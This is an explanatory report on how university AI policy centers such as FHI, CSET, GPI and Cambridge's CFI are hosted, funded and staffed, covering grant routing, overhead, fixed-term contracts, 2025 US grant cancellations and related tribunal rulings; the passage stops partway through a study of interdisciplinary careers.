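# Institutional design problems of interdisciplinary AI policy centers at universities

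## What is a university AI policy center, and who controls it?

A university AI policy center is a research unit that brings together scholars from several disciplines, typically philosophy, law, economics, political science and computer science, to study how governments, companies and the public should deal with artificial intelligence. Some of these centers work on present uses of AI, such as voter profiling or military planning. Others grew out of research on long-term risks that could destroy humanity or permanently damage its prospects. An early example was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Universities use the names "center," "institute," "laboratory" and "program" inconsistently, so this report calls all such units centers.

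A center's longevity and independence depend a good deal on who employs its staff, who holds its grant money, and who can sign its employment and grant agreements. Outsiders rarely see these arrangements. Longevity here means how long a center keeps its staff, budget and program, though its name may survive much longer. Independence means that it can choose its questions and publish its findings without a funder, host or outside employer being able to stop it.

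### Departments and centers

A department is a discipline's permanent home in a university. It teaches the degrees, hires the professors and has the main say in who is promoted. In the United States it also normally holds the tenure lines, the posts in which a scholar can earn permanent employment. In Britain a permanent post is usually an open-ended contract, one with no end date, and it too normally belongs to a department.

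A center has its own budget and is responsible for a particular problem. But centers rarely control "the two most valued prizes of academe, degrees and tenure", as Mark Emmert (1990) wrote in *Bridging the Gap*, an essay on research centers at American city universities. Many of their staff are not faculty members and have no place in the faculty senate. Clark Kerr, who ran the University of California, called such researchers the "unfaculty".

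Some universities write the division between research units and departments into their rules. Under the University of California's *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), a research unit gets no budgeted faculty posts and may not confer professorial titles, unless the university's president authorizes an exception. A professor who works in one holds the title through a department. The unit must involve at least two departments, its head must normally have tenure, and the university will not create one to do what an existing department already does. Departments normally have no expiry date, but *V. Research Units*, a set of university procedures, gives units that span several campuses five-year terms. These units lapse automatically unless they ask for a review, and after fifteen years they must justify their existence again.

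Centers are attractive because they can move quickly and work across disciplines. Deciding how a government should inspect a company's AI models, for example, requires expertise in law, computer science and political science, and no single department would hire for all three. Emmert thought that centers' marginal position was both their strength and their weakness.

### Following a grant from the funder to a salary

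Suppose a British university has a small AI policy center directed by a philosopher. The center's host department is the faculty of philosophy. A host department is the faculty, department or school that employs a center's staff, holds its money and approves its appointments. A charitable foundation likes the director's plan for a study of model inspection and is ready to pay £900,000 over three years.

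The foundation's grant is soft money, meaning income from grants and gifts that ends on a set date. Hard money is recurring income from tuition fees, core government funding or an endowment. The grant is also restricted, because the foundation has tied it to one named project. A center may spend unrestricted funding on any of its work. Even a small amount is valuable, because the director cannot use the inspection grant to keep a good researcher who works on another subject.

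The center and its sums are invented, but the route is Oxford's. It comes from an edition of the University of Oxford's *Financial Regulations* from before 2018, since the edition still mentions a funding council that the government abolished that year. Oxford has often amended the rules since, so some thresholds and job titles may have changed. The official text, the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), lists amendments up to 7 August 2026.

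The director cannot send the application herself. Oxford required all bids for outside research money to go through Research Services, a central office, which checked whether accepting any bid of £20,000 or more might breach guidelines on acceptable funding. If a pro-vice-chancellor, a senior university officer, judged that it might, a special committee made the decision. Gifts of £20,000 or more went through the same review. Two offices outside the center can therefore stop the project before the foundation receives a formal bid.

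If the foundation agrees to pay, it contracts with the university, because the center has no legal existence of its own. The University of Sheffield's *Authorised signatories* page likewise states that the university is the legal party to all contracts and that only staff authorized by its finance director may sign them. At Oxford, the director of Research Services signed research contracts, as could the vice-chancellor, the registrar and the finance director. Heads of department could sign for their department's ordinary business, but could sign research contracts only if one of those officers delegated the power. They could also commit no more than £100,000 on the department's behalf. The authority to commit a sum like £900,000 lay with the division, a group of departments, whose limit was £1 million.

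These signatures protect researchers as well as constrain them. Sheffield says its rule is partly meant to protect staff's right to publish and to keep the university from accepting unduly onerous terms. A director who could sign alone might, when funding is short, accept a clause that lets the funder veto a report.

The money next arrives in a university bank account. Oxford treated all such money as the university's income, even when a donor gave it to an individual because of that person's connection with Oxford, and allowed bank accounts only in its own name. Staff then have to set up the award before they can spend it. In Oxford's paediatrics department, according to the University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management*, the grants office checks the costing against the award, and Research Services reviews it, creates a project code and passes it to the accountants.

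Part of the £900,000, say £150,000, goes to overhead instead of the research. Overhead, also called indirect costs, pays for buildings, administration and other shared services. Oxford told departments to recover the full economic cost of research wherever possible and, where they could not, to consider the effect on their own finances. When a foundation pays little overhead, the host can therefore see the center's success as an expense.

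That leaves £750,000. Three researchers at £70,000 a year each, including pension and employer's taxes, cost £630,000 over three years, and the remaining £120,000 pays for travel, workshops and part of an administrator's time. But the host has to do the hiring. At another Oxford department, the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, recruitment for a new post begins with a request form, according to its *Managing Awarded Grants* page. Under the Financial Regulations, heads of department also needed written authority from the central personnel office to issue employment contracts, and salaries had to go through the university's payroll.

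The three researchers will get fixed-term contracts, which end on a stated date or when a stated grant ends. Oxford barred departments from giving outside-funded staff contracts longer than their funding. The one exception was a type of open-ended contract that the university can terminate, which departments could use only after taking advice. If the faculty needs six months to advertise and interview, each researcher's contract can last at most two and a half years.

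Once the grant is spent, the host can either let the researchers go or keep paying them and absorb the shortfall in its own budget. An Oxford department that expected a deficit needed prior approval from the body above it and, unless it was spending down reserves, a plan to recover within three years.

The director has the idea and writes the plan, but the funder can decline to fund the center or fail to renew its grant, the central offices can refuse a bid or a contract, and the host can decline to recruit. Any of them can end a center's work without closing it. By the Future of Humanity Institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed only in 2024.

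Directors and outside funders can both shape what a center studies. Emmert ranked the director as the most influential person in a center and outside funders second, and warned that a large grant could quickly push aside the center's original goals. The ranking is based on administrators' experience in American universities, not on a count, but it fits the case of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to the foundation's page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The grant went to Georgetown, but the foundation's case for it relied on the founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if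 Matheny left.

The foundation, CSET's main funder, continued its support. CSET had a new director, Dewey Murdick, by the time it announced that the foundation had raised its total funding for the center above $100 million. The later grants, of $8 million and $38.9 million, were for "general support", which let the center choose its own projects.

A researcher at the imagined center might take a dual appointment, which means holding posts at two organizations at once, such as the university and an AI company. Dual appointments between universities are also common. CSET's founding team, for example, included a law professor from Syracuse University. The philosophy faculty has to prepare for research assessment, a periodic official grading of university research that affects funding and reputation, such as the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF). If the director no longer wants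 to ask for signatures, the group may attempt a spin-out and become a separate legal organization, as the Centre for the Governance of AI, once part of Oxford University, did.

### Where the form came from

The arrangement is much older than AI. Emmert traced it to the observatories, academic museums and agricultural extension stations that American universities set up in the late nineteenth century. The number of centers grew very fast after the Second World War, as outside money for research became plentiful. A center gave a funder some assurance that the university would spend a grant on its intended purpose and not on general operations. American administrators came to call these centers organized research units. In Harvard Magazine's *Getting Centered* (2002), the historian Bernard Bailyn recalled that around 1950 Harvard's history professors had belonged to one center outside their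 department, for Russian studies. Half a century later there were at least ten. Emmert gave an estimate of over 5,000 such units in 1990. In the Obama years, *The New Visible Hand*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cited a directory with more than 8,000 in the United States and Canada for science, technology and innovation alone, though that was a loose count.

Roger Geiger, a historian of American research universities, argued in 1990 that universities wanted research centers because centers met society's demands for relevant knowledge and so protected the academic core from the distortions that would have followed if departments had to meet those demands. John King quotes the passage in a review of the literature on research centers. If Geiger was right, universities keep centers at the margin on purpose. The university can offer policy advice without changing what its departments hire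 and promote people for, and the people who give the advice carry most of the risk when demand or money moves elsewhere.

Emmert also described what can happen when a center matures and comes to depend more on its funders than on its university. It may become independent, grow while contributing little to the wider university, agree to follow the university's goals more closely, or close. By 2026, several of these outcomes had occurred at AI policy centers.

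### Six centers

The centers in the table come from three universities. A dash means that a center's short published description of itself does not name a first funder.

| Center | Founded | University and host | First main funder | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | — | Closed April 2024 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | 2016 | Cambridge, within the Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023 | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million over ten years | Open |
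| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | Oxford | — | Closed July 2025 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Georgetown, Walsh School of Foreign Service | Open Philanthropy, $55 million over five years | Open |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | 2021 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Stephen A. Schwarzman | Open |
| Institute for Technology and Humanity, home of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2023 | Cambridge | — | Open |

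Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for an initial three years, and it lasted nineteen. The Global Priorities Institute, which brought philosophers, economists and psychologists to the question of how to do the most good, lasted seven. According to its *About the Institute* page, the Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 with a donation from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. It was housed in the Faculty of Philosophy, which also hosted FHI. By FHI's account, the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising a year earlier. FHI's closure therefore can't be explained by a general refusal by the faculty to house research on AI.

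Georgetown University's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, placed CSET in the Walsh School, where it remains. CSET was recruiting in September 2026, and its vacancy notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, shows that soft money affects research jobs as well. The team's leader must also contribute to funding proposals, help report to funders and attend meetings with prospective funders.

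At Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity has housed CSER, CFI and a third center since November 2023. *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in the publicly funded directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities, listed the institute as active in July 2026, with all three centers still part of it. CFI's core funding may have ended since then. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Huw Price, its academic director at the time, wrote that the center launched in October 2016 and that its core funding was a single ten-year grant. Ten years from the launch was October 2026.

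## What happens when a center's grants run out?

A ten-year grant is long for university research, but a center can use it to hire on normal terms for only about the first seven years. The illustrative budget below shows why. Its size and length match the Leverhulme grant that started Cambridge's CFI, but its costs are assumptions.

### A £10 million grant, year by year

Suppose a foundation gives a center £10 million over ten years. Each researcher costs the grant £100,000 in the first year. Of this, £70,000 covers salary, pension and employer's taxes, and £30,000 covers travel, events and a share of the administrators' pay. The host university pays the director and provides the offices. At that first-year cost, the grant would cover ten researchers for ten years.

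But the grant stays fixed while salaries rise. If costs go up by 3% a year, one post costs £100,000 × (1.03¹⁰ − 1) / 0.03, or about £1.15 million, over the decade, so £10 million covers 8.7 posts. A director who hires eight people has about £830,000 left at the end, while one who hires ten runs out of money late in the ninth year.

The host university uses three-year contracts and, like Oxford, does not let a contract outlast its funding. With ten years of funding, a researcher who starts on the first day can have three full contracts, then a final one of at most a year.

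| Contract starts at the beginning of | Years of funding left | Longest contract the center can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 3 years |
| Year 4 | 7 | 3 years |
| Year 7 | 4 | 3 years |
| Year 8 | 3 | 3 years (the last full contract) |
| Year 9 | 2 | 2 years |
| Year 10 | 1 | 1 year |

If recruitment takes six months, the director has to advertise the last full-length contract in the middle of year seven. At the start of year eight the center still has almost £3.9 million and looks prosperous from outside, but everyone it hires after that gets a shorter contract than existing staff.

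Suppose a researcher needs a year to find another academic job. The original eight researchers know that their third contract ends with year nine and that the center can offer them only one more year after that. They should start applying at the beginning of year nine, when the center still has two years of funding, and the ones with the best prospects will probably leave first. To keep the team together, the director needs a new grant by the end of year eight. If the next funder takes a year to decide, the center has to apply by the end of year seven.

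All this assumes that the center renews everyone. FHI, which used contracts of two or three years, did not. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, guessed in the institute's final report that it had offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired (quoted in Pablo 2024). A center with that much turnover recruits all the time, so the shrinking contracts of the last two years affect a large part of its staff.

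### Why a large gift can leave its host short

In the worked budget the host bore the overhead, and the size of that bill depends on who the funder is.

Each year, British universities use a system called the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC) to compare the full economic cost of their research with what funders paid. The full economic cost is what universities spend plus a margin that keeps them sustainable. The latest figures for England and Northern Ireland, from the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), cover 128 institutions.

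| Who paid for the research | Share of full cost recovered, 2024–25 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union bodies | 55.7% | 56.4% |
| UK charities | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| UK research councils | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Industry, overseas charities and other sources | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| Other UK government departments | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| All research, including work that universities fund themselves | 66.6% | 65.8% |

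If the £10 million came from a British charity and covered the average share of the research's costs, the full cost would be £17.9 million. The university would have to find the other £7.9 million, or nearly £800,000 a year, which is about what the eight researchers cost in their first year.

The real gap for a policy center is probably smaller, because the average includes laboratories, while philosophers and lawyers need little more than offices. The calculation also depends on academics' own accounts of how they divide their time, and several universities admitted that their time surveys fell short of the rules. The charity figure also leaves out core government research funding, which came to £2.1 billion in 2024–25 and which universities can use to support charity-funded work. Even so, few host universities could count on having no gap.

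The table doesn't show how much American foundations pay. The official categories group overseas charities with companies, so Open Philanthropy, for example, would fall under "industry". Companies may well pay more than the 76.5% average, and foundations less. If the £10 million did cover 76.5% of costs, the host would still have to cover about £3.1 million over the decade.

Universities cover losses on research mainly with income from other activities. In England and Northern Ireland, research lost £5.5 billion in 2024–25, while teaching overseas and other non-publicly funded students made a surplus of £3.6 billion. Overseas enrolment on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7% that year. A university that relies on those students' fees has good reason to be wary of another large grant that doesn't cover its full costs, even if it values the research.

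Besides the financial burden, a bigger gift gives the host's existing administrators more job advertisements, interview panels, contracts and expense claims to handle. The host can't simply use the research budget to hire more administrators unless the funder agreed to pay for them. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty at the time. Much of it went unspent because, by FHI's account, the faculty had too few staff to handle recruitment and later froze hiring.

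American universities have a similar problem with their own government. They negotiate an overhead rate with federal agencies and add it to their grant budgets. In May 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research outside medicine, tried to limit their rate to 15%. A federal court struck the policy down, but according to guidance updated that July (National Science Foundation, 2025), new awards include a term that would apply the limit to the whole award if the agency later wins the right to use it. At 15%, a center that spends $1 million on salaries and travel brings its university at most $150,000 for overhead.

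### What FHI studied while money was short

The Future of Humanity Institute shows how a center's income can shape its research, because its funding changed so much. From 2005 to about 2014 it was small and had to accept whatever money it could get. By 2018 it was rich by the standards of a philosophy faculty. Most of the evidence comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a participant's account that Sandberg warned would be neither unbiased nor complete.

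FHI began as a three-year project funded by James Martin through a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford, later called the Oxford Martin School. The school's first grant and its extensions totaled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. A second grant, for research on the long-term effects of technology, added £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave about as much.

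According to Sandberg, FHI got 60% of its funding from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors between 2005 and 2016. These sums total a little over £4 million in eleven years, or under £400,000 a year. The breakdown omits the European Union, although the EU paid for FHI's first major project.

That project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics of using technology to improve human abilities. FHI and an Oxford center for practical ethics handled the part on cognitive enhancement (drugs or devices that improve thinking). FHI did the work the contract required and tried to spend the rest of its time on questions it cared about more. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. In these years, Sandberg writes, the staff might have to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". They also felt pressure to write papers that other academics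 would recognize, partly because faculty from outside the institute sat on its hiring panels.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's own aims, and that it caused some concern about a lack of focus. An online comment on the institute's behalf blamed the lack of unrestricted money, which forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots". The comment also warned that donors might then hold the less relevant work against the institute and give nothing. Because the comment was an appeal to donors, the institute had good reason to exaggerate the harm. Still, the problem is real, because a center that takes restricted money for want of any other kind then produces publications that make it seem to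 lack direction.

The Amlin project is a clearer case of a funder choosing the question. Insurers worldwide relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe risk, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could make many of them fail at once, as shared errors had helped to do to banks in 2007 and 2008. By 2015, Amlin and FHI had developed a scoring system for this risk. Sandberg calls the work useful, and it had some connection to FHI's interest in global catastrophes, but it was "not a natural fit". FHI later passed the project to another Oxford institute.

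Short, narrow grants scattered FHI's effort, but the institute still reached its main subject, AI, before it had much money. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. By then it was winding down its enhancement research, because the likely effects of enhancement looked minor compared with those of AI. The Martin School was still the largest funder, and its theme, the great challenges of the century, was broad enough to let the institute change its priorities.

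FHI's funding grew quickly after *Superintelligence*. In 2015 its researchers received $1.8 million in the first round of AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity. The European Research Council gave €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the institute's first eleven years.

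Sandberg describes the foundation's money as generous and unrestricted, which left FHI free to expand where it thought it could do the most good. It started an AI governance program and a biosafety team. In 2018 it began a scheme that let young researchers spend two years exploring, because applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed too attached to narrow topics. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff.

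In the passage Pablo reposted, Sandberg concludes that "long-term funding and less topically restricted funding is more valuable than big funding". The worked budget supports the point about long-term funding. If the foundation paid the same £10 million over five years, the center could hire 18 researchers instead of eight, but it would offer its last three-year contract at the beginning of year three. Staff would have to think about leaving soon after the center finished recruiting.

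FHI's record supports the point about restrictions. Between 2009 and 2012 its researchers decided that AI mattered more than enhancement, and a grant tied to enhancement could not have funded the new work. But size mattered too. The governance program grew into FHI's largest team, and an institute with three researchers could not have built it, however patient its funder. Sandberg was looking back on a very large grant that FHI could not fully spend because it no longer had permission to hire, so it is not surprising that he ranked size last.

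### When the funder cancels

A long grant helps only if the funder keeps to its term. Suppose the foundation in the worked budget cancels its grant at the end of year four. The eight researchers have just begun their second contracts, and their pay for the remaining two years comes to about £1.3 million. The host has to find that money or dismiss them early. The director may also have had no warning, whereas the scheduled end of a grant is known years ahead.

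American centers learned in 2025 what happens when grants run out. In August 2024, the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy, had awarded five colleges and universities about half a million dollars each to create centers on AI and society (*NEH Awards $2.72 Million to Create Research Centers*, 2024). The recipients were Bard College, North Carolina State University, the University of California, Davis, the University of Oklahoma and the University of Richmond. The new centers' subjects included the ethics of AI agents, civil rights and Indigenous protocols for AI.

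In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The University of Oklahoma lost its $498,129 grant on April 2. Hunter Heyck, who led the project there, told OU Daily, the university's student newspaper, that the team had to give up its plans for three annual conferences on AI and society, the first of them in October. In a letter sent in its acting chairman's name, the NEH said it was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The letter was addressed to an administrator in the university's grants office, not to Heyck.

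Lauren Tilton, the director of Richmond's center, had worked on the project for two years and was months from opening when the letter canceling its federal grant came, according to Michigan Public's *Where did U.S. humanities grants go?* (2025). The colleges involved turned to private philanthropy, and the center opened that fall with 23 fellows from ten institutions, as the University of Richmond (2025) announced in October. The fellows, who included professors of chemistry, law, philosophy and German, already had jobs at the member colleges, so the center did not need the federal grant to pay their salaries. Losing the grant would have been much harder on a center that had used it to hire 23 researchers.

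It is less clear whether the UC Davis Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures still has its three-year grant. According to the award database HigherGov, the government reported the grant as terminated in July 2025, but the same entry lists it as ongoing. The center still describes itself as an NEH center.

A center can lose its grants even when its funder likes its subject. The record doesn't support the conclusion that the administration disliked research on AI ethics. In July 2025, about three months after ending grants for one set of AI centers, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH, 2025) reopened its competition for such centers, with $2.5 million for an expected five awards. In August, the University of Cincinnati's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI* (2025) announced a new center after a successful proposal to the NEH. Tilton pointed out that the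 president's own executive orders had made AI a national priority.

Court records show how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, chose which grants to cancel. They pasted descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, without telling the chatbot how they defined the term. They admitted they had not examined the applications, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. They also looked for grants that they thought added to the national debt, a criterion that could apply to any grant.

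The NSF was more explicit about the target of its cancellations, announcing in April 2025 that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation, a subject close to AI policy because it includes deepfakes and automated propaganda. It cancelled more than 400 grants that month, worth around $328 million, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By late May the total had passed 1,700, with nearly 300 in the directorate that funds the social sciences, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had a grant for research on AI literacy end more than a year early. Fiesler told Miller and Zimmer (2025), of The New York Times, that it was the one grant of three that had seemed "totally safe".

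The agency did not let universities appeal, on the ground that it was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It would pay costs incurred up to the date of termination, and universities had 30 days to account for them. It would make no further adjustments after a final payment.

Kate Starbird, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, expected doctoral students and junior faculty to suffer most from grant cuts, since most grant money in misinformation research goes to doctoral students. In a radio interview (Hernandez, 2025, *What NSF funding cuts could mean for misinformation research at UW*), she described colleagues at a conference who had been paying doctoral students with grants that disappeared without warning. Starbird has tenure and did not expect to lose her own job. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that a multi-university institute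 for AI in weather forecasting also lost its NSF funding, and that its leaders feared there would be too few trained people.

The researchers have mostly won in court, but slowly. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered three agencies, including the NSF and the NEH, to reinstate grants to University of California researchers. An appeals court upheld the order in May 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, the government counted about $59 million remaining on the grants from the two agencies. These rulings don't protect researchers at Oklahoma or Richmond.

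A separate ruling in New York, also in May 2026, dealt with the humanities grants more broadly. It came seven months after Oklahoma's first conference should have taken place. Judge Colleen McMahon found that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and had discriminated against viewpoints it associated with DEI. She permanently barred the administration from ending them, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The government had to withdraw its cancellation letters but did not have to pay at once, as The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reported.

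Even prompt reinstatement of a grant does not reassemble its research team. The National Science Foundation's guidance on reinstated awards covers grants whose lead researcher has already left the university and addresses whether the end date will move to make up for the lost months.

American centers can't yet assume 2025 was an exception. By September 2026 the second Trump administration faced more than 30 lawsuits over frozen, disrupted or cancelled education funding, and most were still ongoing, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). The White House had drafted changes to the rules for federal grants, but lawmakers delayed the changes until mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The Education Department was preparing its own rules, which a former official said would give it more discretion over the reasons for cancelling a grant.

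## Why do so few staff get permanent posts?

A center with plenty of grant money may still be unable to give any of its researchers a permanent job, because universities attach most permanent academic posts to departments. Departments fill these posts with people who can teach their students, and their hiring panels judge candidates largely by the standards of one discipline. A researcher who has spent five years studying AI inspection with lawyers and engineers may find that no department needs the courses she could teach, or that the hiring panel does not see her work as part of its subject.

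### Posts that follow the teaching

In 2024–25, 64% of research-only staff at British universities had fixed-term contracts, while 94% of academics who both teach and do research had open-ended ones. Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, calculated these shares from Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) records. Most people a center hires on a grant are research-only staff, who make up about a fifth of the country's academics.

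Teaching seems to explain much of the difference. The share of teaching-only staff on open-ended contracts rose from 46% to 65% over the decade to 2024–25, while research-only staff made much smaller gains. Universities added 1,930 research-only posts in 2024–25, the largest rise of the decade, but three-quarters were fixed-term. But teaching-only posts fell by nearly 3,600 that year, and almost half of those lost were open-ended.

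A department can expect to need someone to teach ethics or microeconomics in 2040, because students arrive every year and most bring fees. It has no such assurance that it will need a specialist in AI inspection. At the £70,000 a year in the worked budget, employing a researcher for thirty years costs £2.1 million at today's prices. A three-year grant covers a tenth of that, and a department that makes the post permanent takes on the rest.

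Some Oxford departments apply this reasoning openly. A guide for staff in one medical sciences department reserves permanent contracts for core roles that the department will always need and that general university income pays for.

*Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, an undated job advertisement from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, offered economists a four-year fixed-term contract at £41,526 to £49,553 a year, with a possibility of extension. Fellows had no teaching load and had to spend at least half their time on the institute's research agenda. GPI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so that faculty would employ the fellow, who would be only an "Associate Member" of the Department of Economics.

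That arrangement gave an economist time and colleagues but no obvious route to a permanent post. The philosophy faculty had more than 150 academics, around 60 of them in permanent posts there or in the colleges, and it had little reason to give one of those posts to an economist. The economics department had nearly 50 permanent faculty and about 850 undergraduates to teach, but it would not come to rely on a fellow who did no teaching.

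GPI openly welcomed applicants who were also applying for faculty jobs and might leave for one after a year or two. Fellows had to write regularly for top economics journals, and applicants had to submit their best economics paper, even if it had nothing to do with GPI's research. A fellow who wrote for those journals would leave with a better chance of a job in an economics department than one who spent all four years on GPI's own questions and published in journals that economists do not read.

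American universities have no close equivalent of the HESA figure. The nearest comes from the American Association of University Professors. Its report *Tenure and Contingency in US Higher Education, Fall 2023* (Colby, 2025) found that 68% of faculty members held posts ineligible for tenure, up from about 47% in 1987. At the most research-intensive universities, the share was about 51%. From 2002 to 2023, the number of full-time posts with no prospect of tenure grew by about 65%, while the number of tenured ones grew by 6%.

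The American 68% and the British 64% cover different groups of staff. For the American figure, Colby counted instructional staff outside medicine, nearly half of whom work part-time, so it includes many people who teach one or two courses and leaves out many research-only staff. It does show that even people who teach for a living now mostly work off the tenure track. A center's researchers therefore compete for tenure lines with many experienced teachers.

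### What happens after four years

Under Britain's *Fixed-term Employees (Prevention of Less Favourable Treatment) Regulations 2002*, an employee who has worked continuously for four years or more on successive fixed-term contracts becomes permanent, unless the employer can justify the latest contract on "objective grounds".

One of the eight researchers in the worked budget starts on the first day and has three three-year contracts followed by a one-year contract. The rule does not apply to the first contract. The University of Oxford's *Fixed-term employee regulations*, its guidance for departments, says that a first contract needs no specific justification and can be of any length. A four-year GPI fellowship on its own would therefore never make anyone permanent. The researcher completes four years of service one year into the second contract, which the rule does cover, and that contract's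 end date then ceases to have effect unless the university had objective grounds for a fixed term when it issued the contract.

In practice, a grant with an end date often counts as objective grounds for a fixed-term contract. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* gives departments six permitted reasons for a fixed term, such as covering for an absent colleague or providing training. Another of the six is that the post depends on an outside grant and nobody expects the work to continue after the money ends, which is true of almost every researcher at a policy center.

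The astrophysicist Kearn Grisdale challenged that reason at an employment tribunal. According to the February 2025 judgment, *Dr K Grisdale v The Chancellors Masters and Scholars*, Grisdale had worked at Oxford since October 2017 on a series of fixed-term contracts, all funded by outside research grants. The contract in dispute ran from April 2022 to March 2025. Grisdale twice asked the university to confirm that the post was permanent, and it refused both times.

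The tribunal asked whether the fixed term met a genuine need and was an appropriate and necessary way to meet it. It decided for Oxford, finding that the university needed to match the contract to the funding and to stay free to change its research priorities. The tribunal accepted that repeated short contracts make it hard for a researcher to plan financially. But it declined to examine how Oxford organized its finances, because the test was whether the need was genuine, not whether it was reasonable. An argument that a rich university could have found the salary elsewhere is therefore unlikely to succeed.

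Seventeen years earlier, another tribunal had reached the opposite conclusion. Andrew Ball, a zoologist, had worked at the University of Aberdeen for nine years on three successive contracts, each tied to short-term outside funding. The tribunal held that the university could not use short-term funding as a reason to refuse him a permanent contract (Newman, 2008, *Historic win for fixed-term employee*). The University and College Union (UCU), which represents academics, expected to use the ruling against other employers. But one employment tribunal does not bind another, and researchers at Oxford continued to spend long periods on fixed-term contracts. An Employment Appeal Tribunal judgment about other matters describes a scientist there whose successive contracts ran from 2003 to 2019.

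Even a researcher who wins permanent status can lose the job when the grant ends. The regulations only remove the end date from the contract. In a 2011 ruling that the Grisdale tribunal quoted, the Supreme Court said that either side can still end such a contract by giving notice. An employer that no longer has money for a post can make its holder redundant, and the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, lists redundancy as a potentially fair reason for dismissal. The University of Bath's *Legal requirements* page tells managers to follow the ordinary redundancy procedure when a permanent employee's grant funding is about to end.

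Oxford's medical sciences guide describes open-ended contracts "subject to funding" for posts that are central to a department's plans and have a reasonable prospect of outside money for the foreseeable future. Staff on these contracts are easier to dismiss. Oxford normally needs a decision of Congregation, its governing assembly of academics and senior staff, before it makes compulsory redundancies, but its procedures generally waive this step when the reason is the loss of outside funding. A center researcher on one of these contracts therefore lacks a protection that a philosophy lecturer has.

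UCU (2025) advises its members to resist employers who present open-ended contracts with "at risk" dates as equivalent to permanent ones. The HESA figures probably count many such contracts as open-ended. If so, the 36% of research-only staff who are not on fixed terms include people whose jobs will end when a grant runs out, and fewer than 36% have lasting posts.

Oxford handles the end of a grant-funded fixed-term contract much like a redundancy, so such a contract differs fairly little from an open-ended one that is "subject to funding". The department must consult the employee at least three months before the end date. After two years' service, it must also offer help in finding another post at the university and usually a redundancy payment. The main benefit of moving to an open-ended contract is having no end date, which matters to mortgage lenders and landlords. In its reports to the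 union, Oxford has noted relatively low take-up of open-ended contracts.

### When one discipline does the judging

Even when a department has a vacancy and a center's researcher can teach what it needs, she has to persuade a hiring panel that her publications are better than those of candidates who have spent their whole careers in the department's discipline. Nearly all the professors on the panel come from that discipline.

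The largest study of what happens to interdisciplinary researchers covers biomedical science. In *Slow convergence* (2024), Berkes, Marion and colleagues followed 154,021 researchers who received doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored each article by the share of its references to work outside its main discipline. An article with 40 references, 16 of them to other disciplines, would score 0.4, which is about the average in their data. A researcher's starting score was the median for their articles from around the time of the doctorate. The study counted a publishing career as over after five years without a publication.

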